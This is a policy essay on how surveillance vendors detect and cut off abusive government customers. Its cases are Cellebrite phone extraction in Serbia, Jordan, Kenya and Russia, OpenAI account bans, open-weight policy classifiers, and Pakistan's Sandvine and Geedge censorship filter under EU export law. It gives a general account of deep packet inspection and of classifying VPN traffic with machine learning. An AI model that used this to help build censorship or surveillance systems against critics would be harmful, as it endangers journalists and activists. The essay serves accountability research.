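In February 2024 Serbian police took Slaviša Milanov, a journalist who covers local news in Dimitrovgrad, to a station after a seemingly routine traffic stop. He left his phone at the reception desk at the officers' request. When he got it back, the mobile data and wi-fi were off, so he asked Amnesty International's Security Lab to examine it. Amnesty International's *A Digital Prison* (2024) reports that the lab found traces of a Cellebrite product. The lab also found spyware of Serbian origin, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Milanov said the police had not asked for his passcode or told him about a search.

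Cellebrite says its software does not install malware, and the findings are consistent with this, since the authorities installed the spyware themselves once the phone was unlocked. Serbia's intelligence agency, the BIA, rejected Amnesty's claims and said it worked within the law. But International IDEA (2024), an intergovernmental body that tracks democracy, reports that legal experts saw no basis in Serbian law for the agency's use of spyware.

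Cellebrite told Amnesty on 16 December 2024 that it was investigating and might end its relationship with the agencies involved. Nine days later the authorities detained a student activist who had tried to attend a ruling-party rally. Amnesty later found that someone had used Cellebrite's tool on the student's phone, according to the SHARE Foundation (2025), a Serbian digital rights group. The Business & Human Rights Centre, which tracks companies' human rights records, reports that Amnesty also had evidence of at least two more cases.

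On 25 February 2025, Cellebrite announced that it had found it "appropriate to stop the use of our products by the relevant customers". The announcement came a year after police took Milanov's phone and 71 days after the company said it was investigating. Amnesty published its findings about ten months after police took the phone, so most of the delay came before anyone exposed the misuse.

Cellebrite did not name the customers or say how it stopped them. Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025) called for a halt to all exports of surveillance and forensic technology to Serbia until the country has independent oversight of how the technology is used.

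### Jordan and Kenya: no known cut-off

Citizen Lab's *From Protest to Peril* (January 2026) covers four phones that Jordanian authorities seized from activists and later returned. Researchers found traces of Cellebrite's tools on all four, and obtained court records from three other prosecutions. The seven cases date from late 2023 to mid-2025, a period of protests over the war in Gaza. Earlier tests suggest that Jordan had been using the tools since at least 2020.

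Jordan's 2023 cybercrime law covers hate speech, "fake news" and "sedition" in the same few articles. The interior minister wrote in March 2025 that Jordan's cybercrime unit most often handled cases of hate speech and incitement to division. One of the seven people, a human rights defender, had criticised Arab governments on X for their policies towards Israel. A court fined the defender 5,000 dinars (about $7,000) for "provoking sedition or strife".

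Both the use of the tool on that phone and the conviction are well documented. But the police had taken screenshots by hand and recorded that they already had enough evidence when they seized the phone, so they probably did not need Cellebrite to win the case. In another case, they needed only to show that a young activist's phone was logged in to the Facebook account behind a post. They copied everything on the phone anyway and found no trace of the account. In the other two court files, the police reported that they had failed to get into the devices. There is therefore no documented conviction based on extracted data in any of the seven cases. The activists still lost control of their messages and passwords, and their contacts may have drawn police attention.

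Cellebrite's public relations firm told Citizen Lab that the company did not "comment on specifics" and pointed to the ethics committee, but did not deny the findings. Freedom House rated Jordan "not free" in 2024, when Jordanian police were using the tools, so a poor score on a well-known index does not seem to be enough for a country to lose access.

In Kenya, police arrested Boniface Mwangi, an activist who plans to run for president in 2027, on 19 July 2025. Citizen Lab's *Not Safe for Politics* (February 2026) reports traces of Cellebrite on his phone from the following two days. He got the phone back in September without its password protection, though he says he never gave police the password. The authorities first said they would bring terrorism charges, but then charged him under a firearms law. Cellebrite did not answer Citizen Lab's questions.

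*Cellebrite cut off Serbia citing abuse of its phone unlocking tools*, a TechCrunch article from the same month, reports that the company dismissed the allegations about Jordan and Kenya and would not commit to investigating them. The Business & Human Rights Centre asked what triggers an investigation, if the allegations about Serbia did and those about Kenya did not. Cellebrite has not publicly explained the difference. Its test may be whether the use was unlawful. In Serbia someone secretly planted spyware, apparently without any legal basis, while Jordanian police were enforcing a statute and Kenyan police were carrying out a search warrant.

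Gee writes that Cellebrite provides its technology for "legally authorized uses". If that is the test, it is a weak one, because a Jordanian officer who copies the phone of someone accused of sedition can say that the law authorises it. Citizen Lab argues that the company should instead ask whether a prosecution is compatible with human rights law, which protects posts like these. The choice of standard matters more than how thoroughly a vendor checks, since a vendor that held each customer strictly to the customer's own national law would have let most of the documented Jordanian cases go ahead.

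### Russia: use after the contracts ended

Cellebrite announced in March 2021 that it was leaving Russia. Six months earlier the Israeli lawyer Eitay Mack had petitioned a court in Tel Aviv over the company's sales to Russia's Investigative Committee, which pursued Alexei Navalny and other opponents of the government.

On 31 May 2021 Russian security officers took Andrey Pivovarov off a plane in St Petersburg. A few days earlier he had dissolved Open Russia, the opposition group he ran, to protect its staff from prosecution. Investigators seized his phone, and Citizen Lab's *Russia Breaks Into Human Rights Activist's Phone With Cellebrite* dates the use of Cellebrite's tool on it to about 17 June, three months after the company's exit. An interior ministry report that Pivovarov received during his prosecution confirms this and lists the terms officials searched for, including Open Russia,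 its founder Mikhail Khodorkovsky, a human rights lawyer and Pivovarov's partner.

In July 2022, a court sentenced Pivovarov to four years in prison for carrying out the activities of an "undesirable" organisation. The Record's *Russia used Cellebrite phone-hacking tool to crack down on dissident* reports that the authorities used documents from the phone to build the case. Unlike the Jordanian files, this evidence connects a named tool with the material it extracted and with a conviction.

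Gee replied that any use in Russia after March 2021 was "entirely unauthorized", and that hardware sold before then would now be incompatible with modern devices. He may be right about 2026, because such tools become outdated quickly without updates. But in June 2021 the equipment worked on an iPhone 12, a model less than a year old. A year after the exit, Russian authorities boasted that they still used Cellebrite on detainees' phones.

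The equipment kept working because it had an offline mode and most of its functions did not need updates. Cellebrite's licence agreement allowed the company to disable its products remotely, but earlier reporting suggests that the feature for doing so was missing or ineffective. SC Media's *Russia reportedly hacked dissident's phone with Cellebrite tools after company cut ties* (2026) reports that it is unclear why the company did not disable the equipment police used on Pivovarov's phone.

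Cellebrite also announced that it would stop selling in China and Hong Kong. Police there reportedly kept getting its products, and those in Hong Kong got them through resellers who also supplied updates. Some governments receive the tools without buying them. The United States and Interpol reportedly gave them to Ghana, whose authorities have arrested journalists and searched their phones for sources.

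The documented delays, as they stood in June 2026, look like this:

| Country | Documented misuse | Findings published | Cut-off | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbia | From February 2024 | December 2024 | February 2025 | One year |
| Jordan | From late 2023 | January 2026 | None known | About two and a half years so far |
| Kenya | July 2025 | February 2026 | None known | 11 months so far |
| Russia | June 2021 | June 2026 | March 2021 | Misuse continued after cut-off |

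The dates of misuse are the earliest that researchers have confirmed by examining phones or court files, so the real delays are probably longer. In Russia the misuse very likely started before the company left, because Mack's petition was about that misuse.

### Shortening the delay

Cellebrite now says that it is moving all its customers to subscriptions and that devices will "immediately stop working" when a licence expires. This is an improvement because a licence can expire on a device that has no internet connection and so can't receive an order to shut down.

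How much an expiring licence helps depends on its length. Suppose licences last a year and Cellebrite drops a customer at a random point in the year. If Cellebrite can't disable the equipment remotely, it will keep working for six months on average. There is a 75% chance that it will still work three months after the cut-off, as it did when officials searched Pivovarov's phone. With one-month licences, the equipment would stop working within a month of a cut-off. But honest police forces would have to renew every month, and a missed renewal could delay a kidnapping investigation.

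Expiring licences do not prevent misuse before the company learns of it. In every case that researchers have confirmed from a phone, the owner got it back and took it to someone who could examine it. Many people would not think of doing so, and police do not return every phone. Pivovarov's lawyer received the phone in 2023, while Pivovarov was still in prison. Pivovarov met Citizen Lab's researchers in 2025, and they published their findings five years after the extraction.

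Citizen Lab proposes that Cellebrite's tools leave a signed mark identifying the customer on every phone they copy, and keep a log that the customer cannot alter. The traces they leave now show that someone used a Cellebrite tool, but not which agency did. In a country with several customers, the company could use the mark to identify which one to cut off, and an agency could no longer blame another. The mark would also discourage secret use of the kind Amnesty found in Serbia. Cellebrite had not publicly agreed to the idea by June 2026. Someone would still have to examine the phone to find the mark, and it would not show why the phone was searched.

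A vendor could learn more if its tools reported each extraction back to it, but police have good reasons to refuse this. The phones in child abuse cases hold the names of victims and witnesses, along with images that nobody should copy unnecessarily, and a foreign company should not browse them. A better arrangement would be a log that contains no phone contents and is open to a judge or data protection regulator in the customer's country. This might work well in Manchester, but a state with weak accountability has, by definition, no judge or regulator who can be relied on to read the log, so the vendor would have to insist on reading it itself.

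### What OpenAI could see

Cellebrite knows which agency bought its tools, but not whose phones the agency copies. OpenAI can read its users' prompts, but often has to guess who they are. It could see that the users behind the "Peer Review" operation had ChatGPT write pitches for the Qianyue monitoring assistant, analyse documents, fix code and research political figures. It relied on "behavioral patterns and other findings" to conclude that their accounts probably came from China. OpenAI banned them and published the case in February 2025.

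That October OpenAI reported two more bans. One user had been planning a "probe" to scan six social platforms, purportedly for a government client, according to Engadget's *OpenAI has disrupted (more) Chinese accounts using ChatGPT*. Another had drafted a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". Neowin's *OpenAI caught Chinese accounts using ChatGPT for a social media surveillance project* reports that the system was meant to track the movements of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, compare them with police records and send early warnings of travel.

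In June 2026 OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) described a group of accounts, again probably Chinese, that mainly produced comments and cartoons attacking American technology policy and tariffs. Their users, who wrote in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location, also asked for help designing social media monitoring systems. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), they had ChatGPT write code to automate logins on several platforms. They also had it polish their work reports, which disclosed some of their security precautions.

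These users told the vendor a great deal about their projects. Someone who wants a sales pitch has to explain what the product does and who it is for, and a work report on forbidden work reveals the violation. A more careful user could ask for a program that saves web pages in one session and for help with a brochure on "public opinion" in another, and neither request would stand out. The published cases are therefore likely to be the ones that were easy to detect. OpenAI describes its findings as a "limited snapshot" and says the activity appeared to come from individuals rather than from an institution adopting its models.

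OpenAI could not see the monitoring tools at work because none of them ran on its models. In the October cases, the users wanted help with plans and promotional material. OpenAI could not verify whether any Chinese government body had used the product, and it has no way of visiting the customer to check. The users may have been officials, contractors hoping for work, or salespeople exaggerating what they had built.

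OpenAI's bans took effect at once, an advantage Cellebrite lacked in Russia, but in these cases they took away only a writing and coding assistant. The users could have registered again, especially if they already hid their location, or switched to another company's chatbot. The bans probably delayed the projects very little. Publishing the cases may have done more good, because people outside China would probably not have heard of the proposal to track Uyghurs otherwise.

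A vendor could detect and stop misuse much more easily if the monitoring ran on its own servers. If a ministry sends every post to a hosted model with the instruction "flag posts that insult the president", the vendor can read that instruction without needing a forensic laboratory. If the ministry had earlier asked for hate speech, the vendor can also see what day the rule changed. It can refuse the new rule while continuing to serve the old one, which Cellebrite cannot do with a machine in a police station. OpenAI's published cases do not test this, because the people building these tools had chosen models they could run elsewhere.

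Hosting has drawbacks for honest customers too. An election commission that sends posts to a hosted model is giving a foreign company its citizens' political opinions and a list of the people it suspects. That company's own government might demand this data. Vendors also offer some business customers terms under which they store no prompts. A hospital has good reason to want such terms, but a ministry that obtained them could escape most later checks. A hosted vendor also has to decide for itself what counts as repression. A company that refused to flag insults to politicians would sometimes turn away a parliament that wanted to protect women candidates from abuse.

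### Models that take their rules as text

OpenAI also supplies a moderation tool whose use it can't see. Its open-weight classifier from October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard, takes a written policy and a text to judge, and returns a decision on whether the text breaks the policy, along with its reasoning. Users can change the definition of harm by editing the policy, without new labelled examples or further training.

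This is useful to people whom commercial classifiers serve badly. A Kenyan election observer could write a policy that lists local slurs and explains when each one is an insult and when it is a joke between friends. The observer could then read the model's reasoning on the posts it got wrong and correct the policy the same afternoon. People would still need to check the results, particularly in languages the model handles poorly.

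A ministry can write a policy just as easily. It might define hate speech as "content that undermines respect for state institutions", and the model would apply that definition to posts on the ministry's own computers. OpenAI would not know that the ministry had the model, let alone what was in the policy. The model's standard open-source licence does not restrict what people use it for. Some other developers do set conditions, including Meta, which attaches an acceptable use policy to its Llama models, one of which appeared in the code of the "Peer Review" users. But Meta can't see what people do with a copy on their own server, so it has even less information than Cellebrite, which at least knows who its customers are.

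OpenAI learned about the Qianyue tool because the people promoting it used ChatGPT for their sales pitches and code. If they had done that work with an open-weight model on their own machines, neither OpenAI nor Meta would have noticed anything.

The developer of an open-weight model can therefore act only before release. It could train the model to refuse policies that target criticism of officials, but anyone with the weights can remove the refusal with further training. It is also hard to decide which policies the model should refuse, because "posts that insult a candidate" is a reasonable category for researchers who study the abuse of women in politics. The developer could instead keep the model on its own servers and read the policies. That would probably have achieved little in this case, because general open-weight models that accept written instructions were already available. It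 would also have made the tool less useful to small platforms that don't want to depend on a large company.

The argument is different for a model that can do something no open-weight model can. Its developer would decide who gets the capability, and offering it only as a hosted service would keep some users from getting it. That control would last until a comparable open-weight model appeared, which may take months at the present pace of development.

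### What this means for suppliers

A supplier of on-premises tools has most of its influence before delivery. Refusing a sale works even if the vendor never learns what the customer would have done. But this is also when the vendor has the strongest commercial reason to sell. Cellebrite told American regulators in 2021 that revelations of abuse could hurt its revenue, but a sale brings in money immediately, and the revelations may come years later or not at all. Outsiders would find Cellebrite's customer screening easier to trust if the company published the countries it has dropped, the scores that led to each decision and the kind of evidence that starts an investigation.

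After delivery, the vendor can still stop updates and let a short licence run out, but to do so in time it needs to hear about misuse from someone other than the customer. Amnesty and Citizen Lab have been investigating misuse of Cellebrite's tools without pay, and the company has often refused to discuss their findings. A vendor could pay for independent examinations of returned phones and promise to suspend a customer while it looks into a credible report. Such a promise could have prevented misuse in Serbia, where the authorities held the student activist while Cellebrite was still investigating. A suspension on 16 December would have come nine days before they held the activist, provided that the company could actually stop the equipment.

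For speech monitoring, a vendor could also combine the two forms of supply. The customer would keep the posts and the software on its own servers, but the software would accept a new definition of harm only with the vendor's digital signature. The vendor would then see every change to the definition without seeing anyone's posts. An election commission could add a new slur within a day, and the vendor could refuse a request to flag insults to the president. Engineers would have to make the signature check hard to remove, and officials could still misuse correct flags or search for a person by name. A customer could also avoid the check entirely by using a free model without one.

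A police force cut off by Cellebrite could also go to a competitor. In accusing Citizen Lab of bias, Gee said it had never investigated Magnet Forensics, a Canadian rival that sells similar products worldwide. Privacy International names the Swedish company MSAB among the suppliers whose phone-extraction technology German authorities have used in asylum cases.

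## Pakistan's web filter: when one supplier leaves and another arrives

Pakistan runs a national system that inspects internet traffic and blocks what the authorities forbid. The Canadian company Sandvine supplied equipment for the first version and left the country in 2023. By December of that year, a Chinese company, Geedge Networks, had a second version in place, built partly on machines Sandvine had left behind. Vendors under pressure to drop a repressive customer often say the customer will simply buy from someone else. Pakistan is the best-documented case supporting this argument, although the order of events makes it a poor test of American export controls.

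### How the filter reads traffic

Data crosses the internet in packets, small chunks with a header that gives the numerical addresses of sender and recipient. An ordinary router reads only the header. A deep packet inspection device reads further into the packet. It usually sits where a lot of traffic passes, such as the landing station of an undersea cable, and it works in roughly this order:

1. It groups the packets that belong to one connection.
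2. It identifies the type of traffic, such as a web page, an internet call or the encrypted tunnel of a virtual private network (VPN).
3. It identifies the destination. Most websites now encrypt their pages, but a browser normally sends the site's name in readable form when it opens the connection.
4. It compares the type and destination with a list of rules, and then lets the connection through, cuts it off, slows it down or logs who made it.

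Telecom companies use the same equipment to manage congestion and stop attacks on their networks.

Encryption makes it hard for the filter to block particular content. It can see that someone is visiting Wikipedia, but not which article. In February 2023 the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority (PTA), which regulates the internet and runs the filter, blocked all of Wikipedia for a few days over material it considered blasphemous.

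### Why the authorities wanted it

Pakistan's cybercrime law of 2016 lets the PTA block material on grounds that include protecting the glory of Islam, national security, public order, decency or morality. Blasphemy and pornography clearly fall within these grounds, and few Pakistani politicians would defend either. The PTA has acknowledged more than 100,000 blocks, for reasons including "morality", "national security" and "incitement of hate", according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025).

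The official reason for the filter has kept changing. The PTA's first tender, in 2018, was for a system that would crawl the web and use keywords to find "immoral" content, according to Amnesty International's *Shadows of Control* (2025), which presents a year-long investigation. By 2019 the aim was to curb "grey traffic", a term that covered internet calls and VPNs, Dawn reported in *Govt working with controversial firm to monitor internet traffic*. On 1 December 2026 the IT minister, Shaza Fatima Khawaja, told a Senate committee that the firewall and web management system were protecting the country's digital networks, which a firewall can also do, according to Daily Imroz's *IT minister briefs Senate panel on cyber safeguards and connectivity* (2026).

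Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026), in *Geedge Cases*, tried to reach the million most popular internet domains from inside Pakistan and judged 19,406 of them blocked, compared with 1,713 in Myanmar and 86 in Algeria. Myanmar is also a Geedge customer, so the equipment alone doesn't determine how much a country censors. The researchers tested each domain 25 times, looking for connections that broke off during the opening exchange. A bad line could make some sites look blocked, and the test can't show whose equipment cut the connection.

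The researchers did not sort the blocked sites by subject, but pornography probably accounts for many of them. One leaked list of adult websites contained 24,219 domains that their tests found blocked in at least one country. Volunteers had also compiled a list of 670 sites likely to be censored in Pakistan, covering politics, religion and news, and 28 of these were blocked. Most of what a filter blocks can therefore be the harmful content its owners named, even if it also blocks the news sites that matter most to their critics.

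### From Sandvine to Geedge

In 2012 Sandvine was one of five companies that said they would not bid to build a national URL filter for Pakistan, and campaigners celebrated the decision, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pakistan plans for Sandvine to build a web monitoring system*. But in 2013 Citizen Lab found filtering software from another Canadian company, Netsweeper, on the network of Pakistan's largest internet provider.

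The American investment firm Francisco Partners bought Sandvine in 2017, which may help explain why Sandvine changed its mind. Sandvine appears in trade records for Pakistan from that year. It shipped equipment to at least three Pakistani firms that had done government work (Inbox Technologies, SN Skies and A Hamson), and the first Web Monitoring System started up in 2018. The system's keyword search for immoral pages did not really work, but its blocking did.

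Sandvine quit Pakistan in 2023 amid growing scrutiny of its work there, according to The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall’s censorship* (2025). Its successor, Geedge, was founded in 2018 by Fang Binxing, widely known as the father of China's Great Firewall, the system that censors the Chinese internet. Most of what outsiders know about Geedge's work comes from a leak of more than 500 gigabytes of its code, work logs and messages. Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak* dates the leak to 11 September 2025. Amnesty and its partners had seen the material earlier.

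According to one leaked document, by 8 December 2023 the new system was present at four sites, including a cable landing station and two telephone exchanges, and its list of web addresses had 650,000 entries. Whatever month Sandvine left, Pakistan had a replacement working in under a year, partly by reusing what it already had. The early version ran on Sandvine's hardware, and the devices that tap the fibre-optic cables, made by the American company Niagara Networks, also came from the first system. A Hamson, which had imported equipment for Sandvine's version, helped install and maintain Geedge's.

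The filter's new parts came from several countries. ELINC China, a subsidiary of the state-owned China Electronics Corporation, shipped servers made by New H3C to a Pakistani firm. The French company Thales supplied software that checks whether a customer holds a valid licence for Geedge's products. The PTA issued no public tender. Media reports cited by Amnesty suggested that in November 2023 the government had redirected five billion rupees, about $17.9 million, from a research fund to a wider digital infrastructure scheme.

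Pakistan also has a separate phone-interception system, the Lawful Intercept Management System (LIMS). It uses software from the German company Utimaco and monitoring centres from Datafusion, a company in the United Arab Emirates. Amnesty traced shipments for it from 2014 to 2024. The main suppliers responded as follows:

| Company | What it supplied | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Sandvine, now AppLogic Networks (Canada) | Equipment for the first filter | Did not know of Geedge; any reused hardware was off-the-shelf |
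| Geedge Networks (China) | The second filter | None |
| Niagara Networks (United States) | Fibre taps | Answered Amnesty's questions |
| Thales (France) | Licence-checking software | Confirmed Geedge was a client; denied any role in surveillance |
| Utimaco (Germany) and Datafusion (UAE) | Phone interception | Answered early questions in 2024, but not the later letters setting out the findings |

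Amnesty says that Geedge's machines will not operate without Thales's licensing component, but Thales said that Geedge's software does not depend on its product to function, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025). Both could be nearly right. A program that checks for a licence at start-up may not run without one, but its developer can write a different check, so losing Thales would probably have delayed Geedge rather than stopped it.

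The Pakistani government did not reply to any of Amnesty's letters. Germany's government had refused to tell its parliament about export licences for Utimaco and Datafusion. The Canadian export control office acknowledged Amnesty's letter but did not answer its questions.

### What the two systems can do

The filter can block 2 million active sessions at a time, according to The New Arab's *Pakistan spying on millions through phone-tapping, firewall, Amnesty says*. A session is a single connection between a device and a server, and one phone can have dozens open, so blocking 2 million sessions could affect far fewer than 2 million people. The operator can also use the national identity database to see who visited which website, and from which phone and SIM card. The system can read email sent unencrypted between badly configured servers and insert spyware into unencrypted web pages on their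 way to a user. No published evidence shows that Pakistan has used the spyware function.

Analysts use two other Geedge programs to work with the collected records. Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* describes how security agencies can use these programs to search for VPN users and then write new blocking or monitoring rules based on the results.

LIMS is the more intrusive of the two. An agent who enters a phone number can listen to calls, read text messages and see the phone's location. The agent can also see whole pages visited on unencrypted sites, but only the names of encrypted sites. Mobile companies must install the system to operate in Pakistan, and it must be able to cover 2% of users, or more than 4 million people, at once. Dawn's *Pakistani authorities allegedly spying on millions through mass surveillance systems* (2025) turned this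 required capacity into an allegation that the authorities had been watching over four million citizens, though nobody has shown that they were.

Pakistani law requires a warrant for interception, but court records from a 2024 case show that the agencies never obtained one for LIMS. Since that year, intelligence officers above a certain rank have had unlimited access without a warrant. If no judge sees the requests, nobody outside the agencies can say how many people they listen to.

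A journalist told Amnesty International that after he published a story on corruption, officials went to people he had spoken to and asked why he had called them (*Pakistan*, 2025). He now goes months without speaking to his family. LIMS could explain how the officials knew about ordinary phone calls. But he said they also questioned people he had contacted on WhatsApp, whose calls are encrypted and don't go through the phone company's call system. A hacked account or an informer would better explain that, and other journalists did report hacking attempts on their email and WhatsApp, according to EUAA's *Authorities’ surveillance capabilities, including online*. The claim that officials questioned his contacts rests on his account, and the link to LIMS is an inference.

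The same caution applies to the nationwide shutdowns during the May 2023 protests and the February 2024 election, which Amnesty International's *Sombras de control* (2025) lists alongside the filter. A government doesn't need inspection equipment to order phone companies to switch off mobile data.

### The part that machine learning plays

Most of the filter's work needs no machine learning. Comparing a site's name with 650,000 entries is a simple lookup, and Geedge's leaked files contain long lists of VPN servers, which an operator can block the same way.

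Machine learning helps more with VPNs that aren't on any list. In *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning*, Pekár, Plný and Hynek (2026) explain how to train a classifier on statistics about connections, such as the size, timing and direction of packets. This approach still works when the content is encrypted. A VPN connection tends to have a different pattern from a video or a web page.

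Suppose that 5% of connections in a country use a VPN, and that a classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of other connections. About 71% of its flags would be right, against 4.5% for a hate speech classifier with the same error rates, because VPNs are much more common than hateful posts. That is accurate enough for a censor who doesn't mind disrupting some ordinary connections. Some of the correctly flagged connections would belong to companies whose staff work from home.

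The evidence that Pakistan uses such a classifier is thin. Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, hosts a catalogue of the leaked files. It includes a student project that used one day of traffic logs, apparently from a Pakistani site, to train a neural network to spot VPNs and similar services. The project doesn't show that Pakistan's firewall uses such a network, but if the catalogue is right, it suggests that people connected to Geedge used Pakistani users' traffic as training data.

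The original 2018 plan to search the web for immoral pages would depend much more on machine learning. The PTA could now build the system it requested then, using a model that takes its rules as text.

### What the American listing forbade

In February 2024 the US Commerce Department put Sandvine on its Entity List for "facilitating human rights abuses" by supplying web monitoring and censorship to authoritarian governments. The listing restricted what others could sell to Sandvine but did not forbid Sandvine to sell to anyone. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed company any goods, software or technology covered by US export rules, including some foreign-made products that contain American technology, and the department usually refuses to grant one.

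The listing affected Sandvine's whole business. AppLogic described the equipment left in Pakistan as off-the-shelf, which suggests that Sandvine relied on standard hardware, and standard network hardware contains many American parts. A phone company in a democracy would also hesitate to sign a long contract with a vendor that might not be able to get replacements. Leaving the countries that had caused the trouble presumably cost Sandvine less than losing the rest of its business would have. The company withdrew from several dozen countries and promised to "focus on servicing democracies", and the department removed it from the list in October 2024, eight months after adding it. The case for such controls rests on this sequence, because public criticism had not produced a withdrawal on anything like that scale, and Sandvine had not answered when the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre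 asked about Pakistan in 2019.

The listing pushed Sandvine to leave other countries, but the company had already left Pakistan in 2023. Global Voices attributes that exit to "the political pressure of US sanctions", which can only be right if Sandvine expected the listing. It may have, but the published record shows only that scrutiny was growing.

Geedge would be harder to pressure. Its known customers are agencies in Chinese provinces and governments such as those of Ethiopia, Kazakhstan and Myanmar, none of which is likely to drop it over human rights. American sanctions have not deterred its partners either. ELINC, a subsidiary of China Electronics Corporation, shipped servers to Pakistan years after Washington sanctioned another subsidiary over similar exports to Venezuela. Geedge does use foreign parts, though. The H3C servers are a model usually built around Intel processors, and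 the fibre taps and licensing software were Western. Restrictions on such parts could raise its costs and cause delays, but Chinese companies could probably replace them eventually.

### Did refusing supply work?

Pakistan offers a strong case for the view that refusing to supply these tools is pointless. The government had a substitute for Sandvine within a year: Geedge, a company that does not answer letters and is beyond the reach of Western shareholders, courts and newspapers. Geedge also improved the system's ability to detect and block VPNs, according to Global Voices, so Pakistanis may be worse off than if Sandvine had stayed.

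But that argument holds only if Pakistan bought from Geedge because Sandvine left. The government may have wanted a new system anyway. The old one was five years old, the mass protests of May 2023 had frightened the authorities, and trade data on surveillance AI show that weak democracies tend to buy from China in years of unrest. Sandvine might also have sold Pakistan better VPN blocking if it had stayed, since the improvement may be due as much to the five years that had passed as to the change of vendor.

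How easily a customer can replace a vendor also depends on when it looks for another. In 2012 Geedge did not exist, and the government needed about six years to get its first national system, although Netsweeper's software filled part of the gap. By 2023 a company was selling a whole national firewall as a product. A vendor's refusal has more effect while few others can supply the same thing, so it is better to act early on new kinds of monitoring tool.

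Geedge's arrival does not excuse Sandvine's original sale. Sandvine's equipment served the first filter for about five years, and Geedge then built on it. The equipment stayed in Pakistan after Sandvine left, as Cellebrite's devices did in Russia. If Sandvine had taken its machines back or disabled them, the second system would have needed more new hardware from the start. Expiring licences like those Cellebrite is adopting would help less here, because a standard server can be wiped and used to run anyone's software.

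### What would show that the replacement cost something

A refusal can still do some good when the customer finds another supplier, if the replacement comes later, costs more or works less well.

Records of which websites were blocked would be the best evidence of a delay between Sandvine's exit and Geedge's replacement system. Several groups regularly test which sites people can reach from inside Pakistan. If banned sites became reachable for some weeks in 2023 and were then blocked again, Sandvine's exit gave Pakistanis a partial break from censorship. If they stayed blocked, the old machines kept working until the new ones replaced them. Geedge's leaked work logs may also show when each installation site switched to the new equipment.

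The reported five billion rupees is of little use for comparing costs unless we know how much of it went on the filter. A fair comparison would need the prices of hardware, yearly support and training from both contracts, and would have to allow for the second system's extra functions. If a government pays twice as much for a much stronger filter, the refusal has not necessarily left it worse off.

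Quality is the hardest to judge, because a filter that works worse for the PTA may be better for everyone else. *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak* (Ablove, Walker and colleagues, presented in August 2026) describes building and running a copy of Geedge's main product from the leaked code. The product included code copied from several other parties, and in one case updating the database that recognises apps made a core program restart. But *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes the product as about as insecure and badly written as its Western counterparts, so Pakistan may not have lost anything by the change. In 2024 Pakistanis complained of slow internet, and rumours blamed a new Chinese firewall. Speed measurements from before and after each site switched over could test whether the new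 firewall slowed it. A slower internet would be a drawback of the replacement, though mostly for ordinary users.

Pakistan alone can't show whether a supplier's withdrawal generally makes a difference, but Sandvine left several dozen countries. Researchers could compare the number of blocked sites in each country before and after Sandvine left, using similar countries that never had its equipment as controls. Of Geedge's four named foreign customers, only Pakistan is known to have replaced Sandvine with Geedge. Elsewhere, other vendors may have filled the gap, and some governments may have kept the old machines running without support. Vendors who say that refusing to sell is useless have not checked whether there are countries where nobody replaced Sandvine, though there may be some.

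## The European Union's export rules for surveillance technology

Two European companies, Thales and Utimaco, supplied software for Pakistan's filtering and phone interception systems. Regulation 2021/821, the European Union's law on dual-use items, took effect in September 2021 and requires companies to get their government's permission for some exports of this kind. One of its aims is to keep European surveillance technology away from governments that use it against critics. It covers phone interception equipment fairly well. Most harm-monitoring tools probably fall outside it, because coverage depends largely on what a product was designed to do, and governments usually repurpose these tools after delivery.

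### The list and the catch-all

Annex I of the law lists more than 1,800 dual-use items. A company needs an authorisation to export any of them from the Union, even if the buyer's purpose is lawful. The *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024), issued by the Council of the European Union and the European Commission, describe six kinds of surveillance tool on the list. Three deal with communications: systems that intercept phone and radio signals, systems that index the traffic on a national internet network, and software that police use to analyse intercepted communications. The other three are code-breaking tools, forensic tools that bypass a device's lock, and equipment for delivering and controlling spyware.

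The licensing authority in the exporter's country decides on each application. Under EU rules on arms exports, governments must refuse a licence where there is a clear risk of internal repression. The dual-use law only requires them to take those rules into account, so an official can consider a buyer's bad record and still approve the sale. Human Rights Watch considers this requirement too weak.

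The list mostly follows agreements among governments in international export-control groups, so new kinds of surveillance tool can be on the market for years before the list covers them. Article 5 of the Regulation therefore adds a catch-all control for unlisted "cyber-surveillance items". According to Respectus' *EU* (2024), a consolidated copy of the law, these are dual-use items "specially designed" for the "covert surveillance" of people. They must also work by gathering or examining data in computer or communication systems.

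An unlisted item that meets this definition still needs no licence by default. The requirement can arise in three ways:

1. The authority informs the exporter that the item is or may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. The exporter then needs a licence.
2. The exporter learns from its own checks that the item is intended for such a use. It must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.
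3. A member state passes a law that requires a licence when the exporter has grounds to suspect such a use.

The authority can act on possible misuse, but exporters have to report only intended misuse they are "aware" of. Under the guidelines, this means having positive knowledge of it, and a theoretical risk is not enough. Exporters must also take steps to find out, and Germany's export office warns in a leaflet that "passivity does not protect". But reporting a problem puts the exporter's own sale at risk, and an exporter that asks only routine questions may never learn anything it has to report.

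The Commission publishes a warning about a particular unlisted item only when all member states agree that such exports need a licence, so a single government can block it. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies the arms trade, nevertheless saw promise in the catch-all for unlisted items because it lets governments stop particular sales of tools that also have legitimate uses. That is an advantage over a list, which applies to a tool whatever the buyer's purpose.

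### What the key words mean

The guidelines explain "specially designed" in two ways that don't quite match. Under the first, an item's technical features must be suitable for covert surveillance and objectively enable it. Under the second, covert surveillance must have been the main purpose of the item's development, although it may have other uses. An authority that wanted to control a product would stress its features, and the exporter would stress its purpose. The exporter probably has the better argument, because the guidelines present the second explanation as their conclusion.

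Surveillance is "covert" when the people affected can't readily notice it and so can't avoid it or adjust their behaviour. Even in a public place, it can be covert if someone uses the data for purposes the people don't know about. This describes repurposing fairly well, as when a guard uses a camera to find a villager who has heard that it counts tigers. But an item must also meet the other parts of the definition.

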